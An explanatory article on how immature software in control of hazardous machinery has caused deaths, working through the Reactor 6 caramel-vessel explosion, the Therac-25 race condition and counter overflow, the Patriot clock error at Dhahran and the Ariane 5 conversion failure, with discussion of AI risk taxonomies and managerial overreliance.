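# Immature AI software in control of dangerous machinery: programming errors and managerial overreliance

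## What the risk is and how software reaches a dangerous machine

Computer programs control much of the world's hazardous machinery, including valves in chemical plants, vehicles and radiotherapy beams. Some of these programs now have parts trained on data. An ordinary error in a program that controls such machinery can injure or kill people. The danger is greatest when the software is immature, meaning that nobody has found and measured its failures well enough for the hazard it controls. Immature software often gets control of a machine through overreliance, which means that a person with authority trusts the system more than the evidence of its reliability supports.

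Several of the best documented accidents, including those involving the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the Patriot missile battery, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, involved conventional programs rather than machine learning. They are still relevant to AI because a valve or a motor responds to a command in the same way however a computer arrived at it. They are less useful for learning how to find errors beforehand, because engineers cannot read a trained program line by line as they can a conventional one.

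### Harm that nobody intends

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the harms of AI into four kinds by what drives them. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In mistakes, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. The paper's example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out, unaware that the line needs maintenance.

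They then set mistakes aside, arguing that when no adversary is involved, standard safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically, as it already has for severe harm from human mistakes. But they count harm as severe only if it significantly harms humanity, and they concede that this high bar partly explains the good record. An explosion that kills two workers falls far below it. They also assume that somebody does the safety engineering. Two of their four remedies, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes and deploying it in stages, are decisions for a manager, and nothing in the software enforces them.

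*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies harms by whether they are intentional and by whether the AI failed at something people wanted or succeeded at something they did not want. Accidents with immature software are always unintentional, but they can involve either failure or success. A program with a bug fails at its task, while one that correctly follows a bad specification succeeds at a task it should not have been given.

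### The control loop of a heated pressure vessel

A control loop repeatedly measures a process, compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and acts to reduce the difference. On a heated pressure vessel, sensors measure temperature and pressure, and software compares the readings with their set points. The software then commands an actuator, a device that turns a signal into movement, to open or close a valve for steam, cooling water or venting. The contents heat up or cool down, and the sensors detect the change.

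An operator watches all this from a control room and can step in. The manager above the operator decided to buy the system, put it to work and keep it running. In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) extend this chain of control through company policy to regulators and legislators. They also reject the common argument that software is harmless if it only gives advice. If a computer recommends the wrong valve setting and a person follows it, the error still affects the vessel.

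| Part of the loop | How an error can enter | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It drifts, or sits in the wrong place, and gives a normal reading | A second sensor of a different type |
| Software | The program or its specification contains a mistake | Hazard analysis, review and testing before start-up |
| Command | A correct command arrives too late or in the wrong order | A device that blocks commands outside set limits |
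| Actuator | The valve sticks, or moves without a command | A sensor that reads the valve's true position |
| Physical effect | The contents react in a way the designers left out | A relief valve large enough for the worst reaction |
| Operator | The display hides the vessel's real condition | Alarms at the safe limits, and training to leave or shut down |
| Manager | Approval comes without an analysis of the hazards | A documented review with a named person accountable for it |

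One vessel of this kind was Reactor 6, a 2,500-gallon tank at a factory in Louisville, Kentucky, that cooked sugar into caramel colouring. The tank exploded on 12 November 2024, killing two workers and seriously injuring three. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reconstructs the last forty minutes before the explosion. The controller was an ordinary industrial computer. The Board attributed the explosion to chemistry and management and did not name a programming error as a cause, so the case helps show how much of the danger lies outside the program.

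At 2:17 p.m. operators set the targets for the next stage at 12 pounds per square inch and 300°F. The controller closed the vent to let pressure build, turned on the steam, and then adjusted the vent to hold the pressure steady. At 2:39 the vent valve shut without a command. A minute later the controller commanded it to open fully, but it stayed shut. The plant collected no data on the valve's actual position. Because the temperature had not yet reached its target, steam kept heating the vessel until 2:47, when the controller switched to cooling water. By this time the sugar was decomposing, giving off heat and carbon dioxide faster than the cooling could control. A technician tried to move the valve with a wrench at 2:53. The emergency relief opened at 2:54 but could not keep up. The vessel, rated for a maximum of 75 pounds per square inch, burst at 2:57 after a last recorded peak of 237.

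Leveson and Stephanopoulos list what any controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out what state it is in. Reactor 6's controller had a goal. Once the vent stuck, it had lost its normal means of releasing pressure, and it had no reading that would have shown that the valve's position did not match the command. The process model was missing among the plant's managers, who did not understand that the sugar could undergo a runaway reaction. Better code would not have fixed any of these problems, though a position sensor might have shown the operators what was wrong. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant had the same gap between a command and its result. As Leveson and Stephanopoulos note, the display there showed whether power had reached a valve but did not directly show whether the valve was open.

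The later barriers in the loop were already inadequate years before the explosion. After its 2012 tests on another caramel product revealed a violent reaction, the company enlarged the relief valves on the two reactors that made that product. When it installed Reactor 6 in 2021, it copied the relief size of an older reactor and had no document explaining how that size had been chosen. Site procedures required staff to evacuate when the vessel exceeded its safe limits, but no alarm signaled those limits and training on them was poor. The staff stayed in a control room 40 feet away to troubleshoot.

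### Hazards, interlocks and kinds of error

A hazard is a state of a machine or process that can lead to injury, death or serious damage. In the vessel, the hazard is pressure rising behind a closed vent. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a stricter definition from Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the process-safety paper, in which a hazard is a state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Designers can then focus on states the system should never enter and try to rule them out. Chin, who studies catastrophic risks, often treats an AI model's capabilities as the hazard. For machinery, it is more practical to treat the physical state as the hazard, because a relief valve can lower pressure but has no effect on a model's capabilities.

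A safe state is a condition in which the machine cannot do the harm. A radiotherapy machine is safe with its beam off, and a car is usually safe when stopped. The vessel needs its steam shut off, its vent open and enough cooling, because the sugar keeps producing its own heat after the steam is off. Reactor 6's vent valve had an actuator designed to open it if the air supply failed, but the valve stuck closed.

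An interlock is a device that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. On an automated train, an interlock keeps the doors shut until the train has stopped at a platform. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* uses these doors to show how safety rules can conflict, since passengers must also be able to get out anywhere in an emergency. An interlock on Reactor 6 might have cut the steam as soon as the pressure passed a limit. That would have removed one source of heat about seven minutes earlier, but it might not have saved the vessel, because the contents were also heating themselves.

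Who can find a software mistake depends on the type of mistake. A coding error makes a program do something other than what its specification requires. If the specification requires the steam to shut off above 300°F and a programmer reverses the comparison, the steam shuts off below 300°F, and a test against the specification will catch the error. A requirements error is a mistake in the specification itself. If the specification leaves out pressure, the program can pass every test against it and still keep heating a sealed vessel.

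A trained component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's instructions. Suppose a factory trained an image classifier to detect foam through a vessel's window, a check that the Louisville operators made by eye. No line in the classifier defines foam. The training pictures serve as the specification, and if they show only five products, the factory has no written rule for judging the output on a sixth. A reviewer can still examine the pictures and measure the error rate, but has far less to inspect than with the steam rule.

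### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers constantly confuse the two, and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Her main case of reliability without safety is a chemical reactor in England that Trevor Kletz described in 1982. The specification required the computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all its controls as they were. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did as specified. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and its relief valve released the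 contents into the atmosphere, although no component had failed. Freezing the controls is a reasonable response to a fault when the process is steady, but nobody had considered its effect just after the catalyst was added.

Fail-safe design makes a machine safe without making it reliable. A heater that shuts down at every doubtful sensor reading will ruin batches and be unreliable for production, but each failure leaves it in a safe state. People can also make a system safer by being unreliable, in the sense of departing from procedure. Leveson cites operators who prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure that was wrong for the circumstances, and Three Mile Island, where following the instructions contributed to the accident.

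*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies this lesson to current AI research, which it criticises for treating the reliability of a model's outputs as if it were safety. It argues that a system can tolerate unreliable outputs as long as its other parts keep them from becoming hazards. This is encouraging for trained components such as classifiers, which nobody expects to be free of error, but it means that the safeguards behind them, such as relief valves, have to work. Reactor 6's relief valve opened when it should have, but it was a quarter of the size it needed to be.

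### What makes software immature

Engineers have put poorly understood machines to work before. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the high-pressure steam engines of the early nineteenth century, whose boilers exploded often and disastrously. Engineers already knew a good deal about steam in the cylinder and the strength of their materials, but little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Their safety devices did not work because the engineers did not understand the process they were guarding against.

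*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that software failures are systematic, whereas hardware also fails at random. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will wear out by observing a thousand of them. A flaw in a program is present from the start and causes a failure when particular conditions occur. Every copy of the program has the same flaw, so a thousand machines running without failure in similar conditions is little evidence of how they will behave in different ones.

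Time in service is therefore a poor measure of maturity. The Louisville plant had made this caramel since at least 2012, and had made it in Reactor 6 at least four times without trouble in the month before the explosion. The vent was working during those batches, so they gave no information about what would happen if it was closed. The weakness was in the hardware and the chemistry, but a clean record misleads in the same way when the weakness is in code.

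Maturity also depends on what the software controls and where. An error rate that is tolerable in a program that sorts photographs could be intolerable in one that controls steam. Leveson and Stephanopoulos point out that one cannot call a valve safe without knowing the plant around it, since a part that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. Similarly, a program that has run one vessel well for years can be immature when someone connects it to a different vessel or runs a new recipe in the same one.

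### Where the risk sits in the literature

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts AI systems by whether they become dangerous before or after deployment, and by cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently through changes the system makes to itself. Simple bugs are classed as mistakes before deployment, while undetected bugs, misunderstood commands and ill-considered user orders are classed as mistakes after it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, later used this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

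Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the greatest danger, because its designer can build in every other kind of flaw. He also used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an AI hazard, in which the threat comes mainly from the program's cognitive sophistication rather than the actuators it initially has. A crude program controlling a pressure vessel is the opposite case, because nearly all the threat comes from the valves and the steam. His scheme also has no separate place for the manager who decides that a system is ready.

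The manager appears in Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts risks by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the harm. They list an accident in critical infrastructure under human error and consider it already possible with the narrow AI of their day. They put early adoption of untested AI solutions under a separate heading, for people who "rationally" accept a small chance of a large disaster for their own gain. The likely candidates are owners of AI companies who put profit ahead of safety. The scheme covers catastrophes that could end civilisation and expressly excludes self-driving car accidents, so it classifies the risk but does not measure how often smaller accidents happen.

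They also observe that an accident usually combines errors at several levels: missing regulation, shortsighted decisions by upper management, mistakes by programmers and failures by operators. But they think most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. Leveson disagrees. She argues that the choice of a root cause is arbitrary, because investigators can always trace the chain further back, and they often stop at whatever is familiar or politically acceptable. Her examples include the China Airlines crash at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a modification for the flight control computers, but nobody had formally labelled the computers a cause, so the change was only a recommendation and the airline put it off.

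The Reactor 6 accident supports her side of the dispute. The stuck vent valve set off the final sequence of events, and an investigator looking for one main contributor could have stopped there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board looked further back and found that the relief system was undersized and that managers did not know how dangerous the sugar could be, problems that a new valve would not have fixed.

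## How small coding errors have killed people

Investigators did not blame the program for the explosion of Reactor 6. In two other cases, engineers traced deaths to specific coding errors. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died of complications. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

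Most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements rather than in the code, as Leveson and Turner (1993) point out in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. But coding errors are the easiest kind to follow, because a few sentences are enough to describe the mistake and its effect.

Leveson and Turner had no official accident report, so they worked from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. Their account of the code relies on what the manufacturer told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

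### The Therac-25 and its two beams

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25. Eleven of the machines went into use. Each accelerated a beam of electrons to treat tumours in one of two modes. In electron mode, for shallow tissue, magnets swept the beam across the treatment area so that no spot received too much. In X-ray mode, for deeper tissue, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode.

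A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. It also had a third position, the field-light position, in which a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall. The patient was in danger if the beam fired at X-ray strength while the turntable was in either position other than the X-ray one, because neither the target nor the filter would be between the beam and the patient.

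Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had them too, but for the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

One programmer wrote that software over several years in assembly language, building on code for an older machine, the Therac-6. Several tasks ran at the same time and exchanged information through shared variables, places in memory that more than one task can read and change. The program had no proper way of coordinating the tasks, so one could read a variable and another could change it before the first had acted on what it read. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which task acts first.

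### The error at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that she had meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up and corrected it. She pressed the return key through the rest of the form, saw the message that the beam was ready, and turned it on. She had done the job for some time and typed quickly. Inside the program, this happened:

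1. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a shared variable of two bytes. One byte determined the position of the turntable, and the other determined the beam settings.
2. The data-entry routine read the second byte, loaded the settings for X-rays, and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. The operator reached the bottom of the form, and the keyboard task set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
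4. She went back up and changed the mode. The screen and the turntable changed to electron mode.
5. The data-entry routine was still setting the magnets, and it called a delay routine once for each of them. The delay routine looked for edits only while another flag was on, and it turned that flag off at the end of its first run. It therefore ignored any edit that came while the later magnets were being set.
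6. With the magnets ready, the data-entry routine checked the completion flag. This flag recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the form, but not whether it was still there. The program moved on to the next phase with the X-ray settings still loaded.

The turntable was now in its electron position but the beam was at X-ray strength, and the software did not check whether the two matched. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across.

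The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. Its display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers that measured the dose. The machine classed the fault as a pause, so the operator could resume with a single key. She pressed it, as she normally did, and the beam hit the patient again while he was getting up to find help. The video monitor in her control room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. He died five months later.

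AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face, and he died within three weeks.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. They found that the error depended on the speed of the edit. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. The next day, an AECL engineer told Hager that he could not reproduce the fault. The engineer succeeded only after Hager explained that he had to type quickly.

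### The error at Yakima

The software contained another fatal mistake, unrelated to fast typing. On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then used the "set" command, which should have moved it to the treatment position.

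While the machine waited for its parts to be ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a shared variable called Class3. Another task read Class3 and checked the turntable's position only if the value was not zero.

Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, which made the program skip the position check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 reached zero, and the software turned on the full 25-million-volt beam while the mirror was still in its path. The mirror scattered the beam over the patient's chest. The machine paused, the operator resumed, and the beam came on again. AECL estimated that each exposure delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

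AECL corrected the error with a tiny change, making the routine set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass. There was no need for Class3 to count, since the program only tested whether it was zero.

Nobody knows which errors caused the first three overdoses. Ed Miller, who handled the case at the FDA, thought that the 1985 accident in Hamilton, Ontario, probably had the same cause as the one at Yakima. Leveson and Turner also think a software error was likely at Hamilton, but they treat the idea that it was the same error as speculation.

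### The same error in the Therac-20

After the deaths at Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre used one to teach students. Its fuses had always blown and its circuit breakers tripped when a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. Borger found that new students edited the treatment form in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses because of the same coding error as at Tyler.

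No patient was hurt, because the Therac-20 had protective circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam independently of the computer. When the software set up the machine wrongly, those circuits kept the beam from turning on. The comparison with the Therac-25 is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks, because the two machines had the same coding error but different protection.

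The interlocks also made the error easy to overlook. The tripped fuses were a sign of a software fault, but for years people treated them as a nuisance. AECL then reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the circuits that had made the error harmless. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared that code. In *The Therac-25*, a review of what had changed in thirty years, Leveson (2017) argues that engineers still trust reused code too much.

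### How the manufacturer responded

AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 in March 1983, before any of the accidents. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL explicitly left out any programming errors that remained after testing, and assumed that the computer would go wrong only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

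The fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in a hundred billion) that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 × 10⁻⁹ (four in a billion) that it would select the wrong mode. AECL did not justify either number. If the second figure was meant to apply to each treatment, hospitals could expect one such error in 250 million treatments. The Tyler clinic had treated just over 500 patients before its first accident.

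The company's responses to the accidents followed the same assumption:

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient | AECL's early response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the physicist that the suspected failure was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November | Blamed a switch on the turntable |
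| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer and surgery; survived | Said that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Reproduced the error with the physicist's help |
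| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Chest burns; died in April | Checked the hardware for a week, then found the counter error |

The doses are rough, because the amount of radiation varied greatly when different clinics simulated the faults.

AECL had its best early chance to find a deeper problem after the Hamilton accident. The company could not reproduce the accident, but it suspected that one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position had failed briefly. It redesigned the switch system so that a single faulty switch could not cause the computer to register the wrong position, and it added some software checks. It then told hospitals that the new design had reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. In its report to the FDA, however, it admitted that it could only suspect the cause.

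When a woman at Yakima developed striped burns on her hip in December 1985, hospital staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had ruled out a radiation overdose because AECL had installed new safety devices and claimed such a large improvement in safety. In February 1986, AECL sent two pages of technical reasons supporting their view and said there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then, AECL had investigated the accident at Hamilton, and the Marietta patient had sued the company.

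AECL also turned down changes that others had requested. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable. In November, the Canadian regulator requested an independent interlock and asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume with one key. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could resume from five to three but did not install the interlock. The sensor might well have prevented the second Yakima overdose, when the turntable was in the wrong place. It would probably not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, when the turntable was in the position for the corrected prescription but the beam settings were wrong. Ending the treatment at the first fault could have spared the first Tyler patient and the second Yakima patient their repeat exposures.

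After the second accident at Tyler, AECL sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape the switch contacts open. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard, and on 2 May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of correction. When the machine's users met that summer, they learned that the Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock to check the electron gun's current, which AECL called redundant, though the users disagreed.

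In September 1986 AECL told the FDA that its planned corrections improved safety by "many orders of magnitude". Hospitals kept using the machines under temporary instructions while they waited for the corrections, and the second Yakima overdose came less than four months later. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the planned changes would have prevented that overdose if they had been installed. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise against routine use until the corrections were ready. The final plan included the turntable sensor that the consultant had proposed two years before and a circuit that could shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software.

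Leveson writes that in every software-related accident she has investigated or read about in thirty years, someone had used a calculated probability to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Her sample contains only accidents, so it does not show how often such calculations are right. But AECL's calculations clearly did harm, because they left out the part of the machine that failed and gave hospital staff a reason to dismiss a patient's injury.

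### The Patriot's clock

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that uses radar to find incoming aircraft and missiles and fires missiles to intercept them. Its designers expected it to operate in Europe against targets flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf War the Army put it in fixed positions to defend against Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains why the battery at Dhahran failed. GAO staff checked the Army's explanation against the battery's assembly-language programs.

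When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system processed only the radar signals from an area around the predicted position, called the range gate. If it found the object there, it confirmed that the object was a Scud and kept tracking it. If the range gate was in the wrong place, the system filtered out the missile's signals.

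The computer's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To obtain seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. That number has no exact binary form. It begins 0.000110011001100 and repeats for ever, much as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers were only 24 bits long, so the program used a version that stopped after 23 binary places. The result was too small by about one part in a million:

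- Stored value: 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046
- Error at each tick: about 0.0000000954 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error after 100 hours: about 0.3433 seconds

This error alone should have been harmless. Robert Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the computer started. If both pulse times are too small by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error.

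According to Skeel, programmers made the actual coding error when they adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. They added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately, but did not use it in all of the half a dozen or so places in the program that needed it. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one. Suppose the system had been running for 100 hours and two pulses were one second apart. With the old conversion for both pulses, the computer would still get almost exactly one second, but with the new conversion for only the later pulse, it would get about 1.34 seconds and look for the Scud too far along its path.

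Skeel does not say who told him this, and GAO's report attributes the problem more generally to the loss of precision. His explanation fits GAO's figures, though, and it accounts for the error's failure to cancel out. GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
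| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere in the report, GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours.

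### The warning and the late patch

The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, the office in Alabama that managed the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Since the error grew in proportion to time, simple multiplication would have given the limit of 20 hours, but nobody at the office did the calculation. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

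Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a correction was on its way. They did not specify how long that was, because they presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

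The crew could have cleared the error without waiting for a software fix. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A message telling crews to restart every few hours would have kept the error small, but someone would have had to work out how long the computer could run before the error became dangerous.

The battery fired no missiles at the Scud, which killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The coding error explains why the battery did not try to intercept the missile, but it is less certain that an attempt would have saved the soldiers. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), testimony given two months after the agency's report on Dhahran, found that the main documents did not support the Army project manager's claim of success against 70 percent of Scuds.

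### Why testing and experience did not reveal the errors

Both systems had worked many times. Leveson (1995) writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, that the Therac-25 software ran correctly tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. A slow typist could use the machine for far longer than that without ever completing a correction during the eight seconds in which it could trigger the error. Miller concluded that testing is unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator doing something at a precise moment.

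The Patriot error would have been much easier to find. It grew steadily, and eight hours of recorded data were enough to show it. But only a long test would have revealed the problem, and the designers had planned for short running times. The Army carried out an endurance test after the war. During the war, American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used them, and their data revealed the shift.

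In both cases, people gradually moved outside the conditions in which the software worked. The operator at Tyler became faster with practice, and the Army left its batteries running because the threat was constant. Neither change would have looked dangerous to someone who did not know the code.

The Therac-25 and the Patriot also lacked an independent device to limit the damage. The Therac-25's dose display was wrong during overdoses, and the only real indication of an overdose was the patient's reaction. At Dhahran, the Patriot used the same faulty time calculation to determine where to look for the missile, and GAO describes no separate check on the result. The Patriot would have needed a different kind of safeguard, however. Shutting off the beam makes a radiotherapy machine safe, but a missile battery that shuts down during an attack leaves people undefended. Firing can be just as dangerous,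 as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The Patriot needed a second way of calculating the time, or an automatic restart between attacks.

Rare conditions are as hard to test for in trained components as in conventional code, and errors may be harder to repair. Once Hager could produce the fault on demand, AECL could find the flag that the program cleared too early and move the instruction that cleared it. Engineers who reproduce an error in a trained component may have no such instruction to move, and retraining can change the component's behaviour in other situations.

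The Therac-25's code was readable, but correcting the known errors did not make the machine safe. Disabling the cursor key did not fix the counter that failed at Yakima. By February 1987 the FDA also knew that some editing keys could start the beam, and that the program could replace a very low prescribed dose with a different value without telling the operator. One of the agency's directors wrote that he was not convinced these were the last dangerous features, and the FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. Miller later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error that might cause a wrong dose, but that he was confident the added hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe.

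## When the program follows its specification and the specification is wrong

The Therac-25 and the Patriot failed because of coding errors, which is unusual. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, where the specification left something out or mishandled some condition in the machine or its surroundings. This is an expert judgement rather than a count of accidents, but it is plausible because the usual ways of finding software errors are much better at catching mistakes in the code than in the requirements.

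A program can pass every test even though its specification omits the speed of a new rocket or the time a pilot needs to make sense of several warnings at once, just as the steam controller's specification omitted pressure. Reading the code will not reveal the omission, because the missing fact is about the rocket or the pilot. More careful programming will not help either, because the programmer would only follow the mistaken specification more exactly. Someone who knows the machine has to check whether the specification suits it.

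### Ariane 5's unneeded calculation

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight, uncrewed. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the failure to software that had worked well on the previous model, Ariane 4.

The rocket measured its position and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit that combines gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. It carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

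Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. This calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so it has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. On Ariane 5 it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, with this result:

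1. The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. The program converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value was too large to fit, and the conversion caused an error.
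3. The specification required a unit to report any such error, save a record of it and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first.
4. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason, leaving the main computer with no working unit.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
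6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, the boosters began to separate, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

Engineers had deliberately left the failed conversion unprotected, though the failure looks like a coding error. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of failure, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of those three, the horizontal bias, did stay within the limit on Ariane 4. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

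The order to shut down made the error fatal. The Ariane programme planned for random hardware faults. When one unit's hardware breaks, it makes sense to turn that unit off and use the other. But a backup doesn't protect against a mistake in software that both units run. The Board noted that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". If the units had kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's attitude, an error in a calculation nobody needed would probably have done no harm.

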